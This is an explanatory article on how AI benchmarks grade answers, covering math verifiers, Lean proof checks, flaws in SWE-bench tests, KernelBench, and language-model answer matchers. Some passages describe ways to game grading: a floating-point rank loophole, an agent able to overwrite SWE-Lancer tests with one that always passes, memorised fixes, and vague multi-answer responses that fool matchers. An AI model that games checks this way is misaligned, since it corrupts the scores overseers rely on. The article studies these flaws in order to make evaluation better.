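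One solution puts (i − j)² in row i and column j. This expands to i² − 2ij + j². Each of the three terms is a number that depends only on the row times a number that depends only on the column, so the rank is at most 3. The same argument works for (a_i − a_j)² with any list of different numbers a_1 to a_n. Choosing powers of two gives (2^i − 2^j)². The top left corners of the two matrices look like this:

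```
(i − j)²            (2^i − 2^j)²

0  1  4  9            0    4   36  196
1  0  1  4            4    0   16  144
4  1  0  1           36   16    0   64
9  4  1  0          196  144   64    0
```

A grader that compared responses with the first matrix would reject the second. The verifier accepts both, because it tests only the size, the diagonal, the signs and the rank.

In the original problem, from a 2012 university competition, contestants had to find the smallest possible rank. The answer is 3 for any n above 2, which is easy to guess. Asking for a matrix prevents guessing but drops half of the problem, since a model can get full credit without showing that a rank of 2 is impossible. Balunović and colleagues adapted other problems in similar ways. They changed "prove that there are infinitely many" to a request for a certain number of examples, and "find the maximum" to a request for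 an object that attains it.

Verifiers can contain mistakes too. Each problem's authors wrote a program that solves it and confirmed that the verifier accepts the result. The team also gave a language model the solutions and checked that it could get credit for them. This check exposes unclear format instructions and verifiers that reject correct answers. The team still had to drop five problems later and correct the verifiers of five more.

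The paper's appendix includes the verifier for the matrix problem. As printed, the code requires every entry to be positive, but a correct matrix has zeros on the diagonal, so the code would reject every correct matrix. The team's tests should have caught such an error, so it is probably only in the printed version.

The same code calculates the rank in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which treats extremely small values as zero. Suppose a 10 × 10 matrix has a 1 in row 1, column 2, another in row 2, column 1, and 10⁻²⁰ in every other off-diagonal entry. Its true rank is at least 8, but the program would calculate 2. A model is unlikely to stumble on this loophole, though one trained to satisfy the verifier might find it.

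A verifier also has to parse a response before testing it. OpenAI's o3-mini often wrote matrices and lists that the verifier couldn't parse. Telling the model what was wrong with the format and letting it try again up to twice raised its accuracy by about 15 points.

### Changing the numbers

Because the statements contain symbols, Balunović and colleagues could produce several *variations* of most problems, for example by setting n to 7 or 12 in the matrix problem. The 121 problems yield 455 variations. *Average accuracy* is the share of each problem's variations that a model solves, averaged over the problems. *Robust accuracy* is the share of problems for which the model solves every variation.

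If a guess works on one variation with probability *g*, it works on *m* independent variations with probability g^m. For example, a guess with a 20% chance of success on each variation passes all four of four variations only 0.16% of the time. The guesses aren't independent if the model applies one rule to all the variations. A model that guesses (i − j)² will pass for every n, but it has then found a general solution, even if it can't explain why the formula works.

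The best model in the paper, o3-mini, had an average accuracy of 60.5% and a robust accuracy of 41.3%. With an independent 60.5% chance of solving each variation, it would have solved every variation of only about 15% of the problems. Its successes were therefore concentrated on certain problems, as we would expect from a model that can solve some problems in general but not others. By September 2025, GPT-5 had reached an average accuracy of 82.0%.

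Robust accuracy also falls when a model slips in a long calculation. Balunović and colleagues gave a Gemini reasoning model 24 variations of each of ten problems, including some that were far too small or too large for the benchmark. The model solved nearly all of the smallest ones and did worse as the solutions got longer. Very small variations can be trivial. For example, every matrix with three rows or fewer has rank at most 3. The benchmark leaves out most such cases.

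### Searching instead of reasoning

A model that can run code may solve a problem by brute force, trying candidates until one works. Balunović and colleagues tested two versions of this tactic. In the first, the model wrote a program to search for the solution and couldn't revise its approach after seeing the output. In the second, it could search for solutions to small cases, look for a pattern and extend it to the full problem.

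| Model | No code | Pure brute force | Small cases, then a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 7.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0% | 9.9% | 18.2% |

The team had already revised problems that a simple search could solve. They kept the ones that a model solved by finding a pattern, because they considered this a form of reasoning.

A solution found by search is still correct, so the verifier should accept it. Whether the solution also shows mathematical insight is a question of task validity.

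Like repeated attempts, search weakens the protection against luck. If one in 100,000 random candidates is valid, a program that tries a million of them and can recognise a valid one has a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one.

### Puzzles and programming contests

For some puzzles, a program can list every solution in advance. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new puzzles from 44 kinds of task, including Sudoku and N-Queens, which involves placing n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another. If a puzzle has several solutions, a solver program finds them all, and the grader accepts any of them.

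The number of solutions to N-Queens varies widely with board size. The last column below gives the chance of success for a guesser that puts one queen in each row and column but ignores the diagonals.

| Board | Solutions | Arrangements with one queen per row and column | Chance of a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 24 | 8.3% |
| 6 × 6 | 4 | 720 | 0.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 92 | 40,320 | 0.2% |
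| 12 × 12 | 14,200 | 479,001,600 | 0.003% |

A key with a single solution would reject 91 of the 92 correct answers on an ordinary chessboard. Listing every correct answer gets slower as the board grows, but checking one answer stays quick. On the 12 × 12 board, a program only needs to compare 66 pairs of queens. A full list, however, also proves that the puzzle has a solution and shows how easy a correct answer is to guess.

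Some small puzzles are easy to guess, even when a program checks the solution exactly. BeyondBench includes satisfiability problems, in which the model sets variables to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. The smallest have three variables and five conditions. If each condition rules out a different one of the eight possible combinations, three combinations still work, so random values satisfy all five conditions 37.5% of the time.

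Checking is also harder if the task asks for the best solution or for proof that no solution exists, because one valid example can't prove either. For a task about ordering matrix multiplications to minimize the number of scalar multiplications, BeyondBench calculates the minimum with a separate algorithm and compares the model's count with it.

Programming contests have long combined these two kinds of check. Contestants submit programs, which the judges run on many inputs. If a problem asks for a shortest route between two towns, several routes may be equally short, so the judges write a *checker* for that problem. It reads the input, the contestant's route and the judges' own solution, and then tests three conditions:

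1. The route starts and ends in the right towns.
2. Every step follows a road that exists.
3. The length equals that of the judges' route.

The checker compares only the route's length with that of the stored solution, so it accepts any of the shortest routes. If the contestant's route is shorter than the judges', the judges have made a mistake, and a careful checker reports it. A benchmark that copies such problems without their checkers and compares outputs as text will reject correct programs.

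### Formal proofs

A program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a language such as Lean. It accepts any valid proof, however long or roundabout, because it doesn't compare the proof with a stored one.

Two versions of one proof from November 2026 show how different valid solutions can be. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, in about 17 million lines of Lean across 175,187 files. Five days later, a team at Anthropic released a version with about 76,000 lines, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report. The team had to rewrite the proof to make it that short. Volunteers had cut only about 8% of the original by deleting unused code.

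*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) documents checks of the long and short versions of the proof. Both passed, though a text comparison would have found little in common between them. Jay reports that building the long version from its source files took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Once it was in a raw form that other programs could read, an independent checker went through it in less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

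A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. Suppose a benchmark's theorem begins "for every whole number greater than 2 and less than 1". No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and a model could get credit for an empty proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) treats these as separate checks:

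- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Lean's mathematical library.
- Dozens of people built the proof without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Rubinstein also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not add the desired result as an extra axiom.

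If the checker is sound and the theorem is stated correctly, a wrong proof almost never gets credit. A correct proof in ordinary mathematical prose also gets no credit unless the model translates it into Lean. The checker doesn't measure clarity. The long proof passed even though, according to Jay, only one of its files contained any comments. Grading how well a proof explains its ideas requires a person or a language model with a rubric.

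### Software tests

Software tests are usually much less complete than a proof checker. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the developers fixed the problem. The model writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the patch solves the problem and whether the rest of the program still works.

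Most of these tests come from the *pull request*, the package of changes in which the developers submitted their own fix. The tests run the program on a few chosen inputs, so they can miss errors that appear on others. They may also depend on details of the developers' fix that aren't in the problem report. Wrong patches can therefore pass and correct ones can fail, and in either case the result lacks outcome validity.

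In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best score on those 500 had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The company chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the problems they reported.

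The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for functions the description didn't specify. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One task with narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its companion program, pyreverse, draws diagrams of the code, and the task is to make the diagrams show the types that programmers have declared for their variables. The developers' fix happened to include a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import this function by name, but the task description doesn't mention it. A patch that draws correct diagrams with a differently named function fails before the tests check any diagrams.

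SymPy, a mathematics library, provides an example of wide tests. Its developers fixed three problems in one function in the same pull request. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a capable model often failed. Tests that reject correct patches cause such failures, so tasks with such tests were more likely to be in the sample. If none of the other 362 tasks had flaws, the share in the full benchmark would be 16.4%. The audit is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, since a model would usually pass those tasks, which would keep them out of the sample.

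Some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of original fixes or task descriptions from memory. When tests require unstated details, a model can therefore pass because it saw the answer in training, while a correct patch from a model that didn't see it fails.

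OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Later in 2026, it audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then studied the code and ran tests for these tasks before a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task.

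| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | SWE-bench Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Tasks found faulty | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% | 87.1% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | at least 16.4% | 27.4% | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some tests are too strict, and some descriptions leave out what the tests require. The reviewers also found misleading descriptions and tests that check too little. The engineers considered such tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review.

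Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, they passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests, lucky guesses about unstated details and memory of the original code could all have helped them do so.

### Wrong patches that pass

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for the opposite error by examining patches that had passed. They collected 11,041 such patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran them against stricter tests, which a language model, GPT-5, had written in two stages:

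1. A program identified the lines of code that affect the developers' fix or depend on it. GPT-5 wrote tests for the lines that existing tests had never run.
2. GPT-5 wrote faulty versions of the fix that still passed the original tests. It then wrote new tests to catch the faults that the tests from the first stage had missed.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, nearly half used the wrong logic and about a third solved only part of the problem.

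Agents lost between 10.6 and 18.4 points. These differences were enough to reorder the leaderboard because the 30 original scores were all within 8.4 points of each other. One agent built on GPT-5 lost the least and rose from 20th to 11th.

In one task, the program has to pass a database password through an environment variable, which must contain text. The original test used only text passwords, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong. The task description, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a critic could object that the new test goes beyond the description. That objection is fair unless an engineer could tell from the surrounding code that such passwords may occur.

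Estimates of this error depend heavily on how hard researchers look for it. The table compares the results with those of UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests.

| Added tests | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Patches rejected | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks with over-strict new tests | 206 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.2 points |
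| SWE-ABS, after correcting those tests | 251 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 points |

Almost a quarter of the rejections in the last row come from the 53 tasks whose new tests Yu and colleagues had to correct by hand. If their corrections missed some unfair tests, the true share of wrong patches is lower than 19.78%. Even without those tasks, the share is 15.2%.

The method gave a similar result on SWE-bench Pro. Among 150 tasks that at least one agent had passed, the stricter tests rejected at least one patch in 97, or 64.7%. OpenAI's reviewers reported lenient tests in far fewer tasks, but their review started from a filter for signs of trouble such as failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few failures.

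OpenAI's audits mostly explain why correct patches fail, while SWE-ABS measures how many wrong ones pass. An evaluator can't combine their figures to correct an agent's score, because the formula requires both error rates for the same agent on the same tasks.

In KernelBench, models write *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors, and the grader compares their outputs with those of a reference program on random inputs. This avoids the `get_annotation` problem, because the grader checks only the result. But Zhu and colleagues found that the random inputs varied only in their values, not in their shape or arrangement in memory. A kernel that worked for the tested shape could pass even if it read the wrong part of memory for another.

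Some functions also gave the same output for every test input. One subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If all the test inputs lie between 0 and 1, every output is zero, so a kernel that always returns zero passes.

To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues had o3-mini inspect three kernels for each task in the benchmark's first level and write tests for any possible flaws it found. They checked these tests by hand and ran them on all the kernels from an earlier project. The original grading had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. This figure comes from one project's kernels, and other models may make fewer such mistakes.

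The model must also be unable to change the verifier. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark based on freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could still modify. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

### Tests that don't depend on one solution

Adding tests catches more wrong patches, but each new test may also reject some correct ones. Suppose a correct patch has a 0.5% chance of failing any one test because it differs from the developers' fix in some harmless way. If these chances are independent, the patch passes all 50 added tests with probability 0.995^50, or about 78%, so more than a fifth of correct patches would lose credit.

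Yu and colleagues ran into this problem with pytest, a program for testing other software. Under a strict setting, pytest crashed when displaying certain data. The developers' fix displayed the data safely and also shortened it to 42 characters, which was not requested in the problem report. One of the new tests required the output to have at most 42 characters, so a patch that prevented the crash but allowed longer output would have failed.

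They found tests of this kind in 53 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 10.6%. They call this figure a false-negative rate, but it is the share of tasks with an unfair test, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

Tests taken from pull requests are prone to such faults because developers write them to check one particular change. According to OpenAI, a good test should ignore unimportant details of the implementation, verify all the required behaviour and resist shortcuts. For example, a test for the pytest problem should turn on the strict setting and confirm that the program displays the data without crashing, but it shouldn't count the characters.

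If a test needs a particular function name or output format, the task description has to state it. In the pyreverse task, a fairer test could run the program on the example in the problem report and look for the variable's type in the diagram, instead of importing `get_annotation`. Even then, the right label would be unclear, because the report describes the desired label as "something like" "a : String", but Python's own name for this type is "str". The test has to accept both labels, or the description has to say which one to use.

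SWE-ABS uses GPT-5 to find tests that are too closely tied to the developers' fix, such as those that require the exact wording of an error message, and to rewrite them to be more general. It then confirms that the developers' fix still passes. This check can't reveal that a test is too strict, because the fix will pass a test modelled on it. Running the tests on several correct patches that people or models wrote independently would be a better check, since a test that rejects one of them must require something the task doesn't.

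## Grading free answers with a language model

A program can run a patch or substitute numbers into an equation, but it can't check whether "via GLUT4" means the same as "through transporter proteins named GLUT4". Answer matching uses a second language model to decide that. The tested model sees no options, so it can't use them as clues, and it can word its answer freely.

### Matching and judging

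Chandak and colleagues use answer matching to turn multiple-choice benchmarks into open ones:

1. Keep only the items that make sense without their options and have a single correct answer.
2. Give the tested model the question alone.
3. Let it reason freely, and take only the final answer, which it marks as such.
4. Show a second model, the *matcher*, the question, this answer and the correct option from the original item.
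5. The matcher returns 1 if the answer means the same as the reference in the context of the question, and 0 otherwise.

Answer matching tolerates different wording, but the matcher's instructions require a response to contain everything in the reference. The response may be more specific, so "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse. Numbers must agree to within 1%. The response "It diffuses in through a carrier protein in the membrane" is true but would fail the glucose item because it leaves out GLUT4.

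An LLM judge gets the question and the response but no reference answer, so it has to work out whether the response is correct. One MMLU-Pro item asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 joules per kelvin, which is the change in the gas alone. The correct answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. A matcher can reject the response by comparing 2.89 with 0, but a judge has to detect that the calculation left out the surroundings, when the rest of it looks right.

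Judging whether an answer is correct can be almost as hard as answering the question. When Chandak and colleagues asked models whether each option was a correct answer, the models were about as accurate as when they wrote their own answers, and small models did worse at checking than at answering. But for some tasks, such as drawing a network that contains a loop, checking an answer directly is easier than matching it to a reference answer, so a verifier is a better choice.

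### Agreement beyond chance

Chandak and colleagues compared grading methods by measuring how often each agreed with the true grade. A plain percentage would be misleading here, because if a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that marks every response correct also agrees with the true grade 70% of the time.

*Scott's π* subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Let P_o be the share of responses on which two graders agree, and let *m* be the share that they mark correct, averaged over the two graders. Then

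P_e = m² + (1 − m)²

π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the grader that accepts everything, m is (0.7 + 1)/2, or 0.85, so P_e is 0.745 and π is −0.18. A grader that marks 60% of the responses correctly and flips a coin for the others gives the right mark 80% of the time. If half of the responses are correct, its π is 0.6.

Cohen's kappa is similar but calculates chance agreement from each grader's own share of "correct" marks. The grader that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0, compared with a π of −0.18. Chandak and colleagues prefer π because, for the same observed agreement, kappa rises as the two graders' shares move apart, so a grader can score higher by being too lenient or too strict overall.

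### Results in mathematics

Chandak and colleagues first tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to questions from the hardest level of MATH, where a rule-based checker provides the true grade.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference | 0.72 |
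| Judging every option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likeliest option text, with the options not shown | 0.07 |

Giving the grader the reference answer mattered far more than the grader's size. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 0.72 to 0.98 with the reference, and a model about 400 times smaller did almost as well.

Judging every option separately produced nearly the right total, with an accuracy of about 50% compared with about 52% from answer matching. But with totals this close, a π of 0.43 means that the method disagreed with the true grade on about 28% of the items. Answers wrongly marked correct and answers wrongly marked incorrect cancelled out in the average, so an evaluator can't rely on the method to find out which problems a model can solve.

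The comparison is somewhat unfair to the methods that use options, because a multiple-choice run has the model attempt the problem again, while a matcher and a judge grade the same text as the rule-based checker. Two free attempts at a hard problem also differ sometimes, so some of the disagreement comes from the second attempt and not from the format. But a second attempt can't explain most of the disagreement, because in most of those cases the model was right only when it had the options.

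### Comparison with human graders

MATH answers can be graded without a language model, so it is more useful to test grading on answers written in words. For MMLU-Pro, Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate the 12,000 questions on whether they made sense without the answer options, and kept the 5,500 that scored at least 8 out of 10. They drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and gave 200 each to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. All four models also answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, which added 792 responses.

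Two of the researchers independently graded every response, using web search and calculators. They rated three things on a scale from 1 to 5: whether the response matched the reference, whether the question was specific enough to answer without options, and whether it had only one correct answer. They kept questions that both rated at least 4 for specificity and uniqueness, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond.

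On both sets, a Qwen3 matcher with 4 billion parameters agreed with one human grader almost as well as the other human did. Larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers were within the range of human disagreement. Judges that did not see the reference answer did worse, and ordinary multiple choice and option-by-option checking did worse still. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini acted as judges, more than 80% of their errors were false positives. In the two-error formula, such a judge has a high *a* and a low *b*, so it raises the scores of weak models most.

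Both the human grades and the matchers' grades depend on the reference answer being right. If it is wrong, a judge that accepts a correct answer counts as too lenient. This may explain some of the judges' apparent errors, since the *BenchMarker* audit flagged a second correct option in many MMLU-Pro items. However, Chandak and colleagues did remove questions that they recognised as having several answers.

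The good results depend on recent models. Grades from Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from July 2023, matched the human grades only about as well as multiple-choice scoring did, or slightly better.

Answer matching was also cheap. Across 17 models and both benchmarks, a run with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher cost no more than a multiple-choice run, and a run with Llama 4 Scout could cost less. Most of the cost comes from the tested model's output, and every model produced more of it when it had answer options to work through. The comparison excludes the work of sorting the questions, which a benchmark needs only once. The two annotators spent about one minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five on each GPQA question, or roughly 60 hours in total.

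### Scores without the options

When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from the usable GPQA Diamond questions, scores fell by more than 20 points across models, and the best model scored 60%. Guessing blindly among the four options on the other 40% would have raised that model's score to 70%, so luck explains at most half of the drop.

Some models also changed rank. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the companies behind the rising models had optimised them for conversation, where users don't supply answer options. Only some of the changes were statistically significant. With 126 questions, a score of 60% on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of more than four points, so small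 changes there are weak evidence of a real difference.

A larger medical study, *From Small to Large* (2026), found an even bigger drop. Its 12 models averaged 82.3% on 2,576 questions with options and 50.9% without. Blind guessing among four options would account for about 12 points of the 31-point drop. Every model's score fell significantly, and the small models scored closer to the large ones when options were given. Models with medical training seemed to depend on the options more than general models did, which is a problem for anyone who chooses a medical model by its exam score.

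Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found a similar drop but no change in the ranking. They tested six chatbots with web search on questions about the day's BBC reports, such as the host city of a round of peace talks. On one day in April 2026, they collected 850 pairs of answers, each with one answer chosen from five options and one given without options. Three language models compared each free answer with the reference. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without options, depending on the grader, and the six chatbots kept the same order under all three graders.

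The graders gave the same verdict on 805 of the 850 answers. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two graders, was 0.915 (1 is perfect agreement).

### When the ranking survives

The two-error formula can reconcile these results. Let *p* be the share of questions a model answers correctly without options, and treat the multiple-choice score as an imperfect measurement of *p*. The rate *a* is then the share of its misses that the model gets right when it has the options. If the options never turn a right answer into a wrong one, *b* is zero, and

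1 − score = (1 − p)(1 − a)

The share of questions a model misses with options is the share it misses without them, multiplied by 1 − *a*, where *a* is the share of those misses that become correct answers when options are given. If *a* is the same for two models, the better one stays ahead. Suppose X answers 60% of the questions correctly without options and Y answers 55%. If *a* is 0.5 for both, X scores 80% with options and Y scores 77.5%. If *a* is 0.6 for Y and still 0.5 for X, Y scores 82% and overtakes X.

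For the news chatbots together, *a* was about 0.55, far above the 0.2 that blind guessing among five options would give, but it probably varied between them. Removing the options lowered Grok 4's score by about 13 points and GPT-4o mini's by about 22. If the same drops applied to their scores over the whole 14-day study, Grok would fall from 95% to 82% and GPT-4o mini from 69% to 47%. The options would then have turned 72% of Grok's misses into correct answers, but only 42% of GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini gained more points because it had more misses, but Grok's higher rate helped to preserve their order.

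The chatbots also differed widely in accuracy, so most pairs would stay in the same order even if their values of *a* were very different. The top three were within two points of each other over the 14 days, and their order on a single day's 100 to 150 questions depended partly on chance. Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models, many with similar scores, so some were likely to change rank.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the answers to several related questions into one list, which makes it harder to find an answer by eliminating the others. This reversed the order of two models on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. In ordinary multiple choice, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points, but elimination had added 20 points to its score and 15 to Gemma's. Without those gains, it trailed Gemma by 1.5 points. Across all the models compared, the gap between best and worst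 grew from 25 to 46 points.

Pooling keeps grading trivial because the model still picks from a list, but the extra options, like any added distractors, have to be plausible. When the pool mixed questions about different passages, every model regained part of the score it had lost, a third on average.

A matcher's mistakes can also reverse the ranking of two close models if its error rates depend on the style of the answers. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model, unless there is evidence that they are equal, and warns that even a small remaining bias can put the wrong model ahead when two are nearly tied.

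Measuring the rates takes answers that people have graded too. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty that remains after correcting a score. In the present notation, if the test itself is very large, the variance of the corrected score is about

[(1 − p)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² b(1 − b)/m₁]/(1 − a − b)²

where people have graded *m₀* wrong answers and *m₁* right ones. Take a model with p = 0.6 and 100 graded answers of each kind. A lenient judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 leaves a standard error of 4.3 points. A matcher with a = b = 0.05 leaves 1.7 points, and the judge would need about six times as many graded answers to do as well. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with ten of each kind, then collecting more of whichever contributes more to the uncertainty.

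### Questions without a single answer

The near-human agreement applies only to questions with one correct answer, and many multiple-choice questions have more than one once the options are removed. "Which of the following is a mammal?", for example, has thousands. For MMLU-Pro, the automatic filter removed more than half of the questions, and the annotators then rejected 38% of the sample. Together, these steps would keep a little over a quarter of the benchmark. The filter was strict because Chandak and colleagues had questions to spare, so more of the benchmark might be usable. For GPQA Diamond, 126 of the 198 questions (64%) remained.

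The remaining questions are also a biased selection. Filtering removed many questions from law, psychology and history, but fewer from subjects with numerical answers. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak in law could therefore rank higher on the filtered version without any change in how it handles options.

If a question has a few correct answers, the benchmark can list them all, and the matcher handles differences in wording. The matcher should reject a correct answer that isn't on the list, but a knowledgeable one might accept it. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, report that some recent models have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers, and call this both a benefit and a problem. A grader that overrules the reference is acting as a judge, so it may make errors more like a judge's.

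When no list will do, a *rubric* tells the grader which qualities to look for. For one set of open medical questions, Warner and colleagues have the grader make four yes-or-no decisions:

- Does the answer make the same central claim as the reference?
- Does it include the details needed to answer the question?
- Does it add claims that could change whether it is correct?
- Does it contain a clear error or unsafe advice?

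An answer that says glucose enters through a carrier protein might be right on the central claim and wrong on the details. A grader giving a single mark would have to treat it as fully right or fully wrong.

They chose their graders by asking people to compare pairs of anonymous verdicts on the answers where the candidate graders disagreed most. GPT-5 mini did best overall, and most tasks also have a second grader. Gemini 3 Flash was otherwise an excellent judge but far too lenient when giving numerical scores, so Grok 4.1 Fast replaced it for those tasks. This procedure finds the grader people prefer, but preferences on the most disputed answers don't give the error rates needed to correct a score.

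*MM-OPERA* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) has 11,497 tasks that ask for connections between distantly related things, such as an armadillo and the fabric Kevlar, which both protect what is underneath. The reference answer is only one possible answer. The grader gives 4 points for an accurate and insightful connection, 3 for a reasonable but incomplete one, 2 for one that is relevant but shallow, 1 for a vague or uncertain answer and 0 for one with factual errors. On 300 responses, GPT-4o gave the same score as human graders 78.3% of the time and was never off by more than one point.

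High agreement between the model and human graders doesn't show that the rubric is a good measure, because both were applying the same rubric. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 55.9% of the available points on one kind of task, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.3%. In a sample of 500 responses, Pro received 1 point nearly 20% of the time for cautious replies such as "unrelated", while Flash tended to offer a superficial connection. If a shallow connection gets 2 points and an admission of doubt gets 1, guessing raises a model's score, just as it does under right-or-wrong grading.

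A second measure in *MM-OPERA* rewards padding. The grader splits the answer into steps and gives each one a quality *s*, usually between 0 and 1. The total is the sum of s × 0.9^t, where *t* is the step number. Every extra step with a quality above 0 adds to the total, although Huang and colleagues say that the measure favours efficient reasoning because later steps count for less. Two perfect steps earn 0.9 + 0.81, or 1.71 points, while four steps of quality 0.6 earn 1.86.

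### Vague and multiple answers

Without answer options, a model that doesn't know the answer can hedge by naming several possibilities or by answering so vaguely that the reference seems to fit. If the grader accepts such responses, guessing raises scores again. Grading instructions meant to be fair to long answers can make this more likely. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o as a grader, with instructions to mark a response correct if any part of it agreed with the correct answer. The instructions also listed grounds for rejection, such as contradicting the correct answer, but a response that names three candidates doesn't clearly contradict any of them.

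In that study, GPT-4o agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of 235 responses and with another on 86.0%. Because the raters used the same criteria as the model, their agreement shows that GPT-4o followed the instructions. It does not show that the instructions excluded scattershot answers.

The matching prompt from Chandak and colleagues has a similar gap. It allows extra possible answers as long as the response includes the reference answer, and it tells the matcher not to assess correctness. A matcher that follows these instructions literally has no basis for rejecting "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" when the reference is "Canberra". Asking the tested model for one final answer and telling the matcher to reject lists of alternatives would fix this for questions with a single answer.

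Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether cheap tricks work in practice. They had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond in the normal way and in three altered ways:

- at greater length, with the same content
- vaguely and with several possible answers, if the model was unsure
- with the correct answer first and a contradictory one later

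One question asks how the wavelengths emitted by a lithium atom that has lost two electrons compare with those of hydrogen. The normal response gives the factor, one-ninth, while the vague one says only that the wavelengths are shorter by a factor related to the square of the atomic number.

Four models then compared the responses with the references, giving either a yes or no or a score from 0 to 1. Under yes-or-no grading, the vague version turned a failure into a pass on at most 9.4% of GPQA Diamond questions, whichever model did the matching. It usually turned passes into failures more often, so the average score tended to fall. With scores from 0 to 1, the vague version did better on up to 48.9% of the questions, but that figure includes rises of only 0.1, so it exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of grading.

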